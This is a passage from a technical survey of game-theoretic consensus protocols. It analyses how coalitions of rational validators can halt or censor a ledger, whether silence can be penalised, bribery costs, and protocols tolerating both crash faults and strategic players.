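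The ties in the top row also depend on voting earning no reward. Srivastava and Gujar assume that honest players take part only while participation is profitable, but the payoff from honest execution is 0 for every rational type. If each successful vote earned even a small reward w, a player who alone stayed silent would lose w, so voting by everyone would be a strict equilibrium. A coalition of four would still prefer a halt whenever α is larger than w. *CoBRA* assumes rewards that cover the cost of voting, and finds recurring periods in which a rational validator does at least as well by following the protocol as by abstaining, whatever the others do.

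### Censorship under honest leaders

Theorem 2 covers the same range of k + t for type 2 players, who gain from censorship but lose from a halt. Srivastava and Gujar call a protocol strongly robust if it is robust and resists censorship. They claim that no protocol is strongly robust against type 2 players.

The coalition picks a transaction to suppress. When an honest player leads, all coalition members stay silent, so the block fails and the next leader takes over. When a coalition member leads, it proposes a block without the transaction, and all members vote for it. The honest players also vote for it because the block is valid. With a coalition of four among ten players, the ledger gains four blocks in every ten rounds, and none of them contains the transaction. Nobody loses a deposit, because nobody has signed conflicting messages.

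Some ledgers encrypt transactions until their order is fixed, so that leaders can't pick out the ones they dislike. Srivastava and Gujar point out that their result still holds for these ledgers, because the coalition rejects every block from an honest leader without reading it, and its own leaders can fill their blocks with transactions they already know.

The proof carries over the assumption that players can block any decision by staying silent, which is false when t0 = 1 and q = 6. In that case, the first honest leader includes the transaction, six honest players vote for the block, and the censorship ends.

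The payoffs are also open to question. A type 2 player loses α when the ledger makes no progress, which happens whenever the coalition blocks an honest leader. The payoff formula suggests counting gains and losses round by round. A coalition of four among ten then gains α in the four rounds its members lead and loses α in the other six, for a net loss of 2α per cycle. Honest leaders are always in the majority in the theorem's range, so patient players always lose by this count. Impatient players may still gain. If the four members lead the first four rounds of each cycle, the early gains outweigh the later losses when δ is below about 0.92.

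Srivastava and Gujar instead count every round as a round of censorship, even those without a block. This is reasonable if the four states describe the whole run, since the ledger keeps growing and never contains the transaction. It also fits validators who are bribed to keep a transaction out until a deadline. The briber cares only about whether the transaction gets in, so a slow ledger doesn't reduce the bribe. But a validator who depends on fees from each block would count rounds without one as losses. The theorem therefore applies to bribed validators, but not clearly to those who depend on fees.

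The coalition can't stay completely silent under an honest leader either, because moving on to the next leader also takes messages. In pRFT, Srivastava and Gujar's protocol, players need n − t0 requests before they abandon a round. With ten players and pRFT's design bound of 2, they need eight requests, but only six players are honest. If the coalition sent nothing, the ledger would stop at the first honest leader, and type 2 players would lose. The members must therefore withhold their votes for the block and then request a new leader. This repair works because an honest player who had received the block too late would send the same request.

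After a few hundred rounds, though, anyone can see that the same four players are always late when the leader is honest but always on time when one of them leads. Under partial synchrony this doesn't prove that they are late on purpose, but other participants in a real system might still suspect it.

Censorship also costs the coalition nothing in this model, unlike in the more recent one in *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo, 2026). Validators in the newer model earn money from fees, bribes and double-spending, and gain nothing from a censored or halted ledger as such. The players who sign a block share its fees equally, so leaving out a transaction costs every signer part of its income. The network is synchronous, fewer than a third of the validators are Byzantine, and the rest are rational.

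Suppose three of ten validators are Byzantine, q = 7, and the pending transactions carry 70 in fees. The three Byzantine validators and four rational ones sign the block. To suppress transactions carrying 28 in fees, the adversary must pay each rational signer slightly more than the 4 that signer would lose, or slightly more than 16 in total. Its three signatures earn 18 from the remaining 42 in fees, so it can afford to do this in every block. To suppress transactions carrying 35 in fees, it would have to pay more than 20 while earning only 15, and would have to cover the difference from its savings. The adversary breaks even when the suppressed transactions carry 30 in fees, or three sevenths of the total.

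Avarikioti and colleagues prove that the share of fees the adversary can suppress using its own rewards is always smaller than its share of the signatures. Transactions with low fees may still stay out of the ledger forever. A halt earns the adversary nothing in this model and requires it to bribe at least one rational validator, but Avarikioti and colleagues set no limit on how long a halt can last.

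## Whether silence can be detected and penalised

The coalition in Srivastava and Gujar's proof halts the ledger and keeps its deposits, because nobody can show that its members withheld their votes. If the protocol could fine them, halting might not be worth it. But unlike a fine for double voting, a fine for silence can't rest on a proof of fraud, so designers have to assume more about the network or accept that honest players will sometimes be fined too.

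### A strike and an outage

Suppose ten players need seven votes to decide. The ledger could stop for an hour in two ways. In a strike, the network works well, but players 7 to 10 want a halt, so they send nothing to players 1 to 6 and ignore everything they receive from them. In an outage, all ten players are honest, but the network holds back every message between the two groups. In both cases, players 1 to 6 receive only one another's votes, and they receive the same votes at the same times.

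If players 1 to 6 could use the messages they hold during the strike to prove fraud against player 7, they could build the same proof during the outage, when player 7 is honest. It must be impossible to prove fraud against an honest player, so they cannot build such a proof during the strike either.

An outsider can't tell the outage from the strike by waiting. When the outage ends, the delayed votes arrive. When the strike ends, players 7 to 10 can send the votes they withheld and backdate them, because a signature shows who wrote a vote but not when it was sent. Questioning the players doesn't help either. In both cases, players 7 to 10 will say that they voted on time and heard nothing from the other six, and the six will accuse them in turn.

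Double voting differs from silence because no delay can make an honest player sign two conflicting votes. Lewis-Pye, Neu, Roughgarden and Zanolini note in *Accountable Liveness* that designers can extend any partially synchronous protocol so that every fork exposes a large group of culprits. This needs no further timing assumptions and can work even if all but two players are dishonest.

### How large a fine would have to be

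A protocol can still fine players for missing votes without proof that they withheld them. Suppose a player's silence completes a halt that is worth G to it. The player misses m votes, each of which would have earned it w after costs, and pays a fine φ for each. Silence is then profitable if

G > m(w + φ).

In the earlier voting game, an outsider could prevent a decision by paying four players about 16 in total. A fine of 100 per missed vote would raise the price to about 416.

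The same fine would cost four honest players 100 each for every vote they missed during the outage. Suppose a player pays 1 to vote, receives 5 if the vote arrives in time and is fined φ if it doesn't. If 1% of honest votes arrive too late to count, an honest player earns an average of 0.99 × 5 − 1 − 0.01φ per vote, which is positive only if φ is below 395. If 10% arrive late, the limit drops to 35. Players who need to earn a profit will leave if the fine is above the limit, so the designers must keep fines low when the network is unreliable. An attacker can also get honest players fined by disrupting their connections so that they appear to be silent.

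A player can't lose more than its deposit, however large the fine. The trader in the earlier example bought four seats with deposits of $1 million each and made $6 million by betting against the ledger. If the protocol confiscated all four deposits, the trader would still be $2 million ahead.

Recording a fine in the ledger also requires a decision, and four silent players can block that decision as they can any other. The protocol therefore needs a way to penalise them without their votes.

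### Convicting silent players on a mostly reliable network

Lewis-Pye and colleagues show that players can identify some of those responsible for a halt if the network is reliable more than half the time. In their model, the network may be unreliable for at most a fraction x of any sufficiently long stretch of time. Setting x = 0 gives synchrony and x = 1 gives partial synchrony. They consider it plausible to measure reliability in periods of tens of seconds over a stretch of tens of hours, with x in the tens of per cent. The protocol must confirm every transaction within one such stretch, and it has missed this deadline if too many honest players are still waiting afterwards.

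Their protocol gives the usual guarantees under partial synchrony when fewer than a third of the players are Byzantine. If x < 1/2 and fewer than half the players are dishonest, it also produces a certificate of guilt after a missed deadline. Except with a small probability that the designers can choose, the certificate names several dishonest players and no honest ones.

The protocol is a slower version of Tendermint, in which a leader proposes a block and the others vote on it in two rounds. Every player forwards everything it receives, so when the network is reliable, player 1 knows that any message it has received by noon will reach player 7 by noon plus Δ. It can then work out when player 7 should have voted and when the vote should have arrived. If the vote is missing, player 1 blames player 7. To leave time for these inferences, each attempt to decide takes 12Δ, or 24 seconds if Δ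 is two seconds.

Honest players never blame one another in a reliable period. If an honest leader's proposal fails in such a period, every honest player blames the same group of at least n/3 players. A dishonest leader could spoil an attempt without exposing anyone, so each period contains several attempts with randomly chosen leaders, and almost every period has at least one honest leader.

In an unreliable period, a majority may blame honest players too. Nobody knows afterwards which periods were reliable, but everyone knows that most were. If four of ten players are dishonest, halting the ledger takes all four, so a majority blames all four in every reliable period. A majority can blame an honest player only in unreliable periods, which are fewer than half. The players can therefore convict anyone whom a majority blames in more than half of the periods.

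Larger groups of dishonest players can take turns being silent. Suppose 49 of 100 players are dishonest and the quorum is 67, so 34 must be silent at a time to prevent a quorum. If 51% of the periods are reliable and the 49 share the silence equally, a majority blames each of them in only about 35% of all periods, which is less than half.

Lewis-Pye and colleagues solve this by first discarding periods in which the blame looks implausible. For each period, they list the players whom a majority blames. Any two groups of 34 from the same 49 culprits share at least 19 members, so the lists from reliable periods overlap heavily. The players keep a period only if its list contains at least a third of all players and has at least a sixth of all players in common with each of at least half the lists, a test that every reliable period passes.

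An unreliable period that passes must overlap with at least one reliable period, so its list contains at least 17 real culprits. Lists from reliable periods contain at least 34. Because most periods are reliable, the average list contains more than 25 of the 49 culprits, so at least one culprit appears on more than half of the lists. An honest player can't appear on that many, because it appears only on lists from unreliable periods.

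The full version of the rule convicts more players. If the designers allow for at most a dishonest players, it identifies at least

a − ⌊(1 + x)(a − n/3)/(1 − x)⌋

of them, up to a small error that the designers can reduce. For a hundred players this gives:

| Share of time the network may be unreliable, x | Culprits identified if a = 40 | Culprits identified if a = 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 34 |
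| 10% | 32 | 30 |
| One third | 27 | 18 |
| 45% | 23 | 8 |

No rule can guarantee more than 34, because 34 silent players are enough to cause a halt and the other dishonest players can follow the protocol perfectly. Lewis-Pye and colleagues prove that protocols of the Tendermint type can't do better than the formula at x = 1/3, apart from rounding. They conjecture that this holds for all protocols.

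Both limits, on the number of dishonest players and on x, apply beyond this protocol. Suppose up to five of ten players could be dishonest, and players 6 to 10 crash. The ledger halts, and players 1 to 5 must be able to produce a certificate against one of the crashed players. But if players 1 to 5 were dishonest and players 6 to 10 honest, players 1 to 5 could ignore the others and produce the same certificate against an honest player. This argument holds even if the network is always reliable, and it covers every protocol that would remain safe under partial synchrony if all players were honest.

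The limit on x comes from a longer version of the strike and the outage. Players 1 to 4 form the left group, 5 to 8 the right group, and 9 and 10 the middle group. Before noon, the left and middle groups hear from each other but not from the right group. After noon, the right and middle groups hear from each other but not from the left group. At most six players are in contact at any time, so they never reach a quorum of seven.

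The right group may be at fault, having withheld its messages before noon on a working network, while an outage cut off the left group after noon. Equally, an outage may have cut off the right group before noon, and the left group may have withheld its messages after noon. In both cases the network is unreliable for half the time, and the honest players receive the same messages. Any certificate against a guilty member of the right group could therefore also be produced when that player is innocent. Lewis-Pye and colleagues extend this argument to every protocol that tolerates as many faults as partial synchrony allows.

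A certificate of guilt is weaker than a proof of fraud because it consists of accusations by a majority of the players. Someone who wasn't there must trust that most players were honest and that the network was reliable more than half the time. If either assumption is false, the certificate may convict an honest player.

For ten players, this result and Srivastava and Gujar's theorem about halts both concern a coalition of exactly four. A designer who accepts the stronger network assumption can therefore threaten the coalition with the loss of its deposits, but this deters only players who would lose more than they'd gain.

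The procedure is also slow. If the deadline is 24 hours, the certificate may take another 48. A coalition can halt the ledger for 20 hours, let it clear the backlog and halt it again without missing the deadline. A 20-hour halt may be enough for a trader who only needs the price to fall for an afternoon.

### Ledgers that keep growing during a halt

Some ledgers let whoever is online add blocks, which avoids the problem of recording a fine during a halt but makes forks harder to punish. According to Lewis-Pye and colleagues, *The Availability-Accountability Dilemma and Its Resolution via Accountability Gadgets* (Neu, Tas and Tse, 2022) proved that no protocol can both stay live while the number of active players fluctuates and expose the culprits after every fork.

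In a system with ten players, players 1 to 5 must be able to confirm transactions by themselves if players 6 to 10 are asleep, and vice versa. Suppose players 6 to 10 only pretend to be asleep, build their own ledger in private and publish it later. The two ledgers conflict, but nobody has voted twice. Each group claims that it was awake and the other was asleep. The only offence is silence, so there is again no proof of who committed it.

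Neu, Tas and Tse respond by adding checkpoints to a ledger that always grows. The players agree on the checkpoints through a separate protocol, which has a fixed set of voters and requires a quorum. When too few voters are online, the checkpoints stop but the ledger keeps growing. A merchant can then accept a payment as soon as it appears in the ledger, or wait for a checkpoint, after which a reversal would reveal who caused it.

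Ethereum combines a growing chain with a voting protocol in a similar way. A block becomes final once validators with two thirds of the stake have voted for it. If more than a third of the stake is silent, no further blocks become final, but the chain keeps growing and can record penalties. The main penalty is the inactivity leak, which gradually reduces the stake of validators that don't vote until the active ones hold two thirds of what remains.

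The leak starts when Ethereum has gone more than four epochs without finality, where an epoch is 6.4 minutes. Each validator has an inactivity score, s, which rises by 4 for every epoch it misses during the leak and falls by 1 for every epoch in which it votes. Under the constants that Ethereum adopted in 2022, an inactive validator with stake B loses

sB / (4 × 2²⁴)

in each epoch. Because the score itself keeps rising, the total loss grows roughly with the square of the time. A validator that stays silent loses about 0.15% of its stake in the first day, 7% in a week and 26% in two weeks.

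If four of ten equal validators fall silent, the other six hold 60% of the stake. Their share reaches two thirds once the silent validators have lost a quarter of their stake, which takes about two weeks. Finality then resumes, even though no one has established why the four were silent.

The leak does little to deter a short attack. In a ledger with the same formula and four silent seats worth $1 million each, a day of silence would cost about $6,000 in leak penalties, while the trader in the earlier example would gain millions. The leak is better understood as a way to restart finality than as a punishment.

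The inactivity leak also weakens safety during a very long outage. If the network splits ten validators into two groups of five, each group sees the other as inactive and reduces the other group's stake on its own branch. After about three weeks, each group holds two thirds of the remaining stake on its branch, so the two groups can finalise conflicting blocks even though no validator has voted twice. Lewis-Pye and colleagues call the leak a heuristic because it has no formal specification and its guarantees are unclear.

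Ethereum's main network lost finality twice in May 2023. The longer episode, on 12 May, lasted more than an hour and triggered the leak. Some validators' software had become overloaded while processing old votes, so those penalised were not attacking the network. They lost at most a few millionths of their stake to the leak, because its penalties start low. A fine large enough to deter the trader would have cost them far more.

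### Paying nobody when too few take part

A protocol can also withhold rewards from everyone when participation is low, so that it doesn't have to decide who was silent. *CoBRA* divides time into windows long enough for every validator to lead at least once. The validators receive a window's transaction fees only if at least n − t0 different validators successfully proposed blocks in it. With ten validators and t0 = 3, at least seven must do so.

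The rule targets coalitions that suppress a transaction by blocking every honest leader. If four of ten validators do this, only those four can propose blocks, and nobody is paid. To earn fees, they must let at least three other validators propose, which makes seven proposers. *CoBRA* allows for at most six Byzantine and rational validators among the ten, so at least one of the seven is honest and will include the transaction.

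Byzantine validators can still save their earnings and use them as bribes. Suppose each window carries 100 in fees, split equally among ten validators. Three Byzantine validators then earn 30 in a normal window. To block honest leaders, they need one more silent validator, who would lose 10 per window and so wants slightly more. Their savings pay for two windows of censorship, after which they must allow another normal one. Savings from many windows would last longer, but they eventually run out too.

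The argument assumes that the Byzantine validators have no money except their deposits and rewards, and that rational validators earn nothing from outside bets. Bribes funded from outside could therefore continue indefinitely. The rule also permits delays. *CoBRA* accepts that a rational validator may leave out a transaction while the bribe exceeds the fee, and guarantees only that the transaction is eventually included. That guarantee is not enough for Alice in the earlier example, who needed her transaction in the ledger by Friday.

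Honest validators lose their fees along with the coalition, but they keep their deposits. An individual validator may also go unpenalised for staying silent. *CoBRA* pays an equal share to every validator that took part in at least one finalised block in the window, so a validator that votes once earns as much as one that votes every time, provided the others keep the window above the threshold.

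The June 2025 version of the paper also pays out fees in proportion to the number of distinct proposers, so eight out of ten would release 80% of the fees. To encourage leaders to include as many votes as possible, a later version multiplies the fees by α/n, where α is the total number of signatures on the window's blocks, capped at n. But when n is ten, two blocks with seven signatures each already bring α to its cap, so the factor as written has no effect in any window that meets the threshold.

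*CoBRA* measures validator participation over a million consecutive blocks of the Cosmos blockchain. In more than 99% of them, participation exceeded five sixths, the level at which the protocol can confirm blocks instantly. The longest run below that level lasted 147 blocks, or about 15 minutes. For Ethereum, *CoBRA* cites average daily participation consistently above 99%.

These figures suggest that fines for missing votes would rarely hit honest validators in normal conditions. They are weaker evidence of how validators behave when paid to stay silent. Daily averages can also hide short outages, when honest validators are most likely to miss many votes at once.

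### What it costs to keep a transaction out

In the model of Avarikioti and colleagues, an adversary that leaves out a transaction must compensate the rational signers for their share of its fee. If only the proposer received the fees, the adversary could stall a block by bribing a single signer with any positive amount.

Suppose the pending transactions carry total fees V, and the adversary wants to leave out transactions worth c. It holds a share ρ of the signatures on the block. The other signers together lose (1 − ρ)c and must receive more than that in bribes. The adversary earns ρ(V − c) from the remaining transactions. It can pay the bribes from this income only if

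(1 − ρ)c < ρ(V − c), which simplifies to c < ρV.

For the earlier example of three Byzantine validators among seven signers, this gives the limit of three sevenths. If only two of the three sign, the limit falls to two sevenths. If none sign, the adversary earns no rewards to pay bribes with, so it has to vote to fund censorship this way. Beyond the limit, it must pay one unit from its own savings for each further unit of fees it suppresses. Avarikioti and colleagues prove that the bound is tight when all rational signers know of the same transactions.

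A user can calculate the fee needed to protect a transaction. When three of seven signatures are against the transaction, its fee must be at least three quarters of all other pending fees combined. If the others total 40, a fee of 30 is enough against an adversary that spends only its rewards.

Outside money raises this price. Suppose Alice offers a fee of 50, the other fees total 40, and Bob finances the adversary. The adversary's rewards let it suppress about 38.6 of the 90 in total fees, so Bob must add about 11.4 for every block that leaves out Alice's transaction. A large contract may be worth that for a few blocks, but the cost mounts if Bob has to keep paying until Saturday. An adversary with savings of S can keep a transaction out of at most 2S/δ blocks if the fee exceeds the threshold by δ in every block.

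The bound protects a share of the total fees much better than it protects an ordinary user. If a thousand pending transactions each carry a fee of 0.07, the adversary can suppress any one of them by paying the four rational signers slightly more than 0.01 each. It earns almost 30 from the rest of the block, so it can repeat this forever. The fee a transaction needs to avoid suppression is even higher in larger committees. With a hundred validators and 33 Byzantine signatures in a quorum of 67, a transaction would need a fee of 33/34 of all the others combined.

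The calculation also assumes that a block can hold any number of transactions. In a full block, a signer who leaves out one transaction can replace it with another that pays almost the same fee, and so needs a much smaller bribe. Avarikioti and colleagues leave open whether their bound can hold when space is limited.

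## Crash faults combined with rational players

Many systems run on machines that one organisation owns, and their designers plan for crashes but not for false messages. Under partial synchrony, a consensus protocol for this setting needs only n > 2c, where n is the number of machines and c is the number that may crash, so five machines can survive two crashes. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2021) examines what happens to this guarantee when some players would profit from a fork.

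In their model, a rational player earns a small positive amount ε when the players agree, and a larger amount g when its own coalition causes a fork. The player loses if the protocol halts or if it falls victim to someone else's fork. Srivastava and Gujar would class this player as type 1. The network is partially synchronous, sending messages does not reduce a player's payoff, and coalition members know who else is rational and who will crash.

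### One rational player among five

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove that no protocol can tolerate both c crashes and k such players when

k + 2c ≥ n,

unless it has a baiting strategy, which pays members of a cheating coalition to expose it before it succeeds.

The proof uses the fact that a protocol tolerating c crashes must be able to decide from the messages of any n − c players. Suppose that nobody crashes and that k + 2c ≥ n, where k is the number of rational players. At most 2c players are then honest, so they can be split into two groups of at most c each. The network delays all messages between the groups, while the rational players communicate with both. Each group hears from everyone except the other group. Because it can't rule out that the other group has crashed, it must decide without hearing from them. The rational players support A in their messages to one group and B in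 their messages to the other, so the protocol forks and every rational player earns g instead of ε.

With n = 5 players and at most c = 2 crashes, three votes must be enough to decide. Players 1 and 2 hold A, players 3 and 4 hold B, and player 5 is rational. Player 5 sends a vote for A to the first pair and a vote for B to the second. Each pair then counts three votes for its own value, so the first pair decides A and the second decides B.

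This bound matches the one from the vote counts for Basilic's deceitful and benign players, with k in place of d. The 2021 proof omits the step showing why the two groups would settle on different values. In their later paper on Basilic, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli supply it using the three-run argument of Dwork and colleagues.

A fork-seeker, a player who wants only a fork, adds just one to the bound because it keeps voting to avoid a halt. Basilic had to expel double voters because its "deceitful" players keep trying to cause a fork even when they can't succeed. A rational player, however, has no reason to attempt a fork with too few partners.

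Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli conclude that a protocol with the best possible crash tolerance can't withstand even one rational player. This is true when n is odd, because c is then (n − 1)/2 and a single rational player brings k + 2c up to n, but it is false when n is even. With ten players, c is at most 4, so one rational player brings k + 2c only to 9. At q = 6, a fork takes two double voters, so one player can't cause one alone. Four players with q = 3 are a smaller counterexample, since this is the classical arrangement for tolerating one Byzantine player.

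The case of an odd number of machines still matters, because an operator who thinks only of crashes has no reason to add a sixth machine to a group of five. The sixth machine doesn't help the group survive a third crash, but it raises the quorum to 4, which prevents a lone double voter from causing a fork. The operator can also keep five machines and raise the quorum to 4. A fork then takes three double voters, but the system survives only one crash.

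Having an even number of machines does not prevent forks if the protocol assumes that everyone tells the truth. If players accept a leader's unverified claim that the group has decided, a leader can fork the protocol by lying, whatever the quorum size.

The theorem also overstates the need for baiting. Its payoffs fix the reward for a successful fork at g, so they leave out any deposit that the protocol can confiscate after the fork. If the player would lose a deposit larger than g − ε, forking would be less profitable than honesty even without baiting. Baiting is also an odd remedy for a lone rational player, who has no rational accomplice to betray the plan.

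### Exchanging one kind of fault for another

A Byzantine player can cause the same harm as either a crashed player or a player trying to create a fork, and Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli use this to transfer guarantees from one model to the other.

A protocol that tolerates s Byzantine players also tolerates s crashed players and s rational ones at the same time. With ten players and a quorum of q = 7, s is 3. If three players crash, the remaining seven can still form a quorum, provided the three rational players vote. A fork requires four double voters, so the three rational players can't cause one even if they all vote twice. A player that crashes while sending its vote may reach only one side, but it can't help both. In total, six of the ten players may be crashed or rational, three of each, although only three may be Byzantine.

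A (k,t)-robust protocol tolerates k + t rational players together with t crashes. With ten players and a quorum of q = 8, a fork requires six players to double-vote, so the protocol can withstand two Byzantine players and three rational ones. It can instead withstand two crashes and five rational players.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli apply this rule to their Huntsman protocol, which uses baiting and needs n > max(3k/2 + 3t, 2(k + t)). With ten players and t = 1, it tolerates three rational players, which the rule converts to four rational players and one crash. They describe this as the greatest robustness so far in their crash model, but a plain quorum of nine tolerates seven rational players and one crash, because nine players can still reach a quorum and a fork requires eight to vote twice. The converted guarantee never goes beyond k + 2c < n, a range that protocols can reach without baiting.

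The reverse direction takes more work, because a Byzantine player may do things that neither a crashed player nor a fork-seeker would do. The construction starts with a protocol that tolerates k rational players and c crashes. It adds signatures and changes four rules:

1. Players discard malformed messages, so sending one is no different from silence.
2. Every player forwards each signed message it receives, so a cheat can't keep a message from some of the honest players.
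3. If a round ends without a real decision, the players start another.
4. A player that holds two conflicting messages with the same signature ignores the signer from then on, so a double voter who only wants to stall becomes a silent player.

This leaves silence and double voting aimed at a fork. The original protocol tolerates silence from c players and such double voting from k. The new protocol therefore tolerates as many Byzantine players as the smaller of k and c, plus any surplus of rational players or crashes. For example, a tolerance for five rational players and two crashes becomes a tolerance for two Byzantine players and three rational ones. A tolerance for one rational player and four crashes becomes a tolerance for one Byzantine player and three crashes, which is the limit for that mixture with ten players and q = 6.

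The original protocol must not depend on baiting for safety, because a Byzantine player may refuse the bait. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli make an exception for baiting that also works with Byzantine players present and still ends in consensus. They acknowledge that the construction does not improve on the best known Byzantine tolerance, considered alone. Since k + 2c is less than n, the smaller of k and c is below n/3, and protocols that tolerate that many Byzantine players already exist.

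The paper's list of Byzantine tactics, however, leaves out steering the honest players towards a particular value. A fork-seeker doesn't care whether players agree on A or B, so the original protocol may let a single player choose the value. The paper's validity condition permits this because it requires only that some player proposed the chosen value. If honest players who all hold A must end up with A, the construction needs another safeguard.

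### Players who prefer a halt

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli deal with halt-seekers in a single remark. If players earned more from a halt than from agreement, this "would lead to all rational players behaving as crash players", and the existing bounds would apply. For a group with c crashed players and k halt-seekers, the existing bound is

n > 2(c + k).

A halt-seeker therefore adds two to the bound and a fork-seeker only one. The table shows how many of each ten players can tolerate.

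| Crashes c | Most fork-seekers | Quorum against fork-seekers | Most halt-seekers (q = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

A larger quorum makes the protocol harder to fork but easier to halt. With one crash, a quorum of 9 withstands seven fork-seekers, but a single halt-seeker can stop the protocol. Lowering the quorum to 6 lets the protocol withstand three halt-seekers, but two fork-seekers can then cause a fork.

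The remark also implies that designers can tolerate some halt-seekers without deterring them. With ten players, they can tolerate four halt-seekers if nobody else fails. This matches the corrected count for Srivastava and Gujar's theorem.

Rational players who withhold messages are comparable to crashed ones only if they gain nothing from a fork or if deposits deter them from double voting. The rule for converting Byzantine tolerance also fails for players who want the protocol to halt. With a quorum of q = 7, three crashes and three such players leave only four votes, three short of a quorum.

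Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli add that players who earn more from agreement than from a fork would behave exactly like honest ones. This is true only if the players don't care which value is chosen.

### Players who care which value wins

In a standard crash-tolerant protocol for three players on a synchronous network, the players spend two rounds exchanging every value they have seen, then decide on the smallest. Bei, Chen and Zhang (2012) show in *Distributed Consensus Resilient to Both Crash Failures and Strategic Manipulations* how one player can manipulate the result without breaking agreement.

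Suppose each player proposes its own number and prefers that number as the decision. Player 2 receives the value 1 from player 1 in the first round but omits it from its second-round message to player 3. If player 2 then hears nothing from player 1, and player 3's message doesn't mention the value 1, player 2 knows that player 1 crashed before reaching player 3. Both survivors can decide 2, which player 2 prefers. In every other case, player 2 decides as the protocol prescribes.

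This trick is safe only if one player uses it. Suppose player 3 prefers 2 to 1 and also leaves out the value 1. In the second round, player 1 crashes after sending to player 2 but before sending to player 3. Player 2 has heard from player 1 and decides 1. Player 3 has not heard the value 1 from anyone since the first round, concludes that player 2 never received it, and decides 2. The two players have caused a fork, although both wanted agreement.

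Player 3 can catch player 2's misreport if player 1 turns out to be alive, because player 2 should then have passed on the value 1. But player 2 can also make the same gain by pretending to crash and sending nothing in the second round. Even on a synchronous network, the others can't tell that the crash is fake.

In *Rational Consensus* (2020, first presented in 2016), Halpern and Vilaça prove that no fair protocol can remove every incentive to deviate. They assume that a player's payoff is highest if the group agrees on that player's value, lower if it agrees on another value, and lowest if it reaches no consensus. A protocol is fair if a value held by m of the players who don't crash is chosen with probability at least m/n, where n is the total number of players.

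Halpern and Vilaça first look for an ex post Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by departing from the protocol even if it knew in advance who would crash, when they would crash, and what everyone preferred. They show that no such equilibrium exists if even one player may crash, however many players there are.

Suppose player 10 holds A and the other nine hold B. If nobody crashes, fairness gives A some chance of winning, and that chance is the same if player 10 crashes after everyone has decided. If player 10 crashes before sending anything, the others can't distinguish this from a run in which everyone holds B, so validity requires B. Moving the late crash earlier removes player 10's messages one at a time. At some point, removing one more message, say to player 3, takes A's chance from positive to zero. If player 3 receives that message, it can pretend that it didn't. The others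 then behave as if player 10 had crashed one message earlier, and B is certain to win, which benefits player 3 because it holds B.

The players still reach consensus and Player 3 has changed only the value they agree on, so this doesn't contradict synchronous protocols that tolerate crashes. The harm is milder than a fork, but it is harder to prevent under this demanding standard. Four players can tolerate one crash and one player who wants a fork, but no number of players can guarantee fair consensus with one crash and one player who prefers a particular value.

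### When a feigned crash is a gamble

In practice, a player rarely knows who will crash. Halpern and Vilaça therefore also consider players who know only the probabilities of crashes, and use a simple lottery to show that a player may still benefit from pretending to crash.

In the lottery, every player broadcasts its value and some random numbers in the first round. The players forward what they have received for c further rounds, where c is the most crashes the protocol allows for. They then use the random numbers to draw one of the players they have heard of, and decide on that player's value. A player that sees more than c apparent crashes refuses to decide, which leaves everyone without consensus.

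Suppose player 1 is the only one of ten players who holds A, and it stops sending messages after the first round. This helps player 1 if player 2 crashed in the first round after reaching only player 1, because nobody else will then learn player 2's value. The draw then has nine entries instead of ten, including player 1's, so A's chance rises from 1/10 to 1/9. The risk is that c other players really crash, because the feigned crash then takes the total over the limit of c.

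Let p be the probability that some player crashes after reaching only player 1 while fewer than c players fail overall, and let r be the probability that c others crash. Write β₀, β₁ and β₂ for player 1's payoffs when its own value wins, when another value wins, and when there is no consensus. Its expected gain is at least

(β₀ − β₁)(1/9 − 1/10)p − (β₀ − β₂)r.

With payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, a player gains by feigning a crash whenever p is more than 180 times r. The gain is tiny, but r shrinks quickly as c grows, because many machines rarely crash at once. Designing the lottery to survive more crashes therefore makes it safer for a player to feign one.

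Halpern and Vilaça repair the lottery in three ways. They draw only from players that still seem to be running, so a player that feigns a crash generally removes its own value from the draw. They split the random numbers into secret shares that the players combine only in the last round, so nobody can predict the draw in time to influence it. They also attach random numbers to messages as receipts. A player that falsely claims to have heard from someone would have to guess a receipt and would usually guess wrong.

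All players must draw from the same list. They find it by looking for the first round in which nobody new seems to have crashed. With c + 1 rounds and at most c crashes, such a round must exist, and everyone still running in that round enters the draw.

Suppose all ten players seem to be running and five of them, including player 1, hold A. If player 1 follows the protocol, A wins with probability 1/2. If it feigns a crash, A normally wins with probability 4/9. Feigning could still help by hiding someone else's crash, which may change the round that determines the list. Halpern and Vilaça's assumptions limit the chance of this to 1/10. Even if A were then certain to win, its overall chance would be at most

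1/10 + (9/10)(4/9) = 1/2,

so player 1 can't do better than by following the protocol.

The repaired protocol is a Nash equilibrium whenever c + 1 < n, which allows up to eight crashes among ten players. This result requires two assumptions about how crashes happen. First, every player must be equally likely to fail in any given way, which is reasonable for identical computers but not if one is known to be unreliable. Second, information must be very likely to reach some surviving player without help from a player who deviates from the protocol. While ten players seem to be running, the chance that it fails to do so must be no more than 5%.

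The threat to abandon consensus must also be credible, because carrying it out hurts the player who does so. Halpern and Vilaça make it credible by assuming that a player who sees another player cheat believes the cheater has already given up on consensus, and so expects no further loss from refusing to decide. This belief is mathematically allowed, but a real player might well think the cheater still hopes for a decision.

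*Rational Uniform Consensus with General Omission Failures* (Zhang, Shen and Zhao, 2022) extends the approach to players that keep running but fail to send or receive some messages. If one player hears nothing from another in some round, it never exchanges messages with that player again. A player that loses contact with more than c others concludes that it is itself faulty and withdraws. The players don't need to determine who caused a broken link, so a player that deliberately withholds messages loses the link just as a faulty one would. The protocol is a Nash equilibrium if n > 2c + 1 and the players can't foresee failures or one another's preferences. With ten players, this allows four faulty ones, half as many as when players only crash.

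Zhang and colleagues also object to Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli's 2021 model, arguing that a player who prefers a fork to agreement is really a kind of Byzantine adversary. The disagreement is partly about labels, but treating fork-seekers as Byzantine makes each of them add three to the bound instead of one, which wastes capacity if they do fear a halt.

### Two colluders who compare notes

Halpern and Vilaça's proof covers only players who act alone. They expect a variant to work for coalitions, but doubt that their assumption holds for large ones. If eight of ten players collude and one of the other two crashes, the assumption requires the crashed player's information to reach the remaining non-colluding player at least 95% of the time without the coalition's help.

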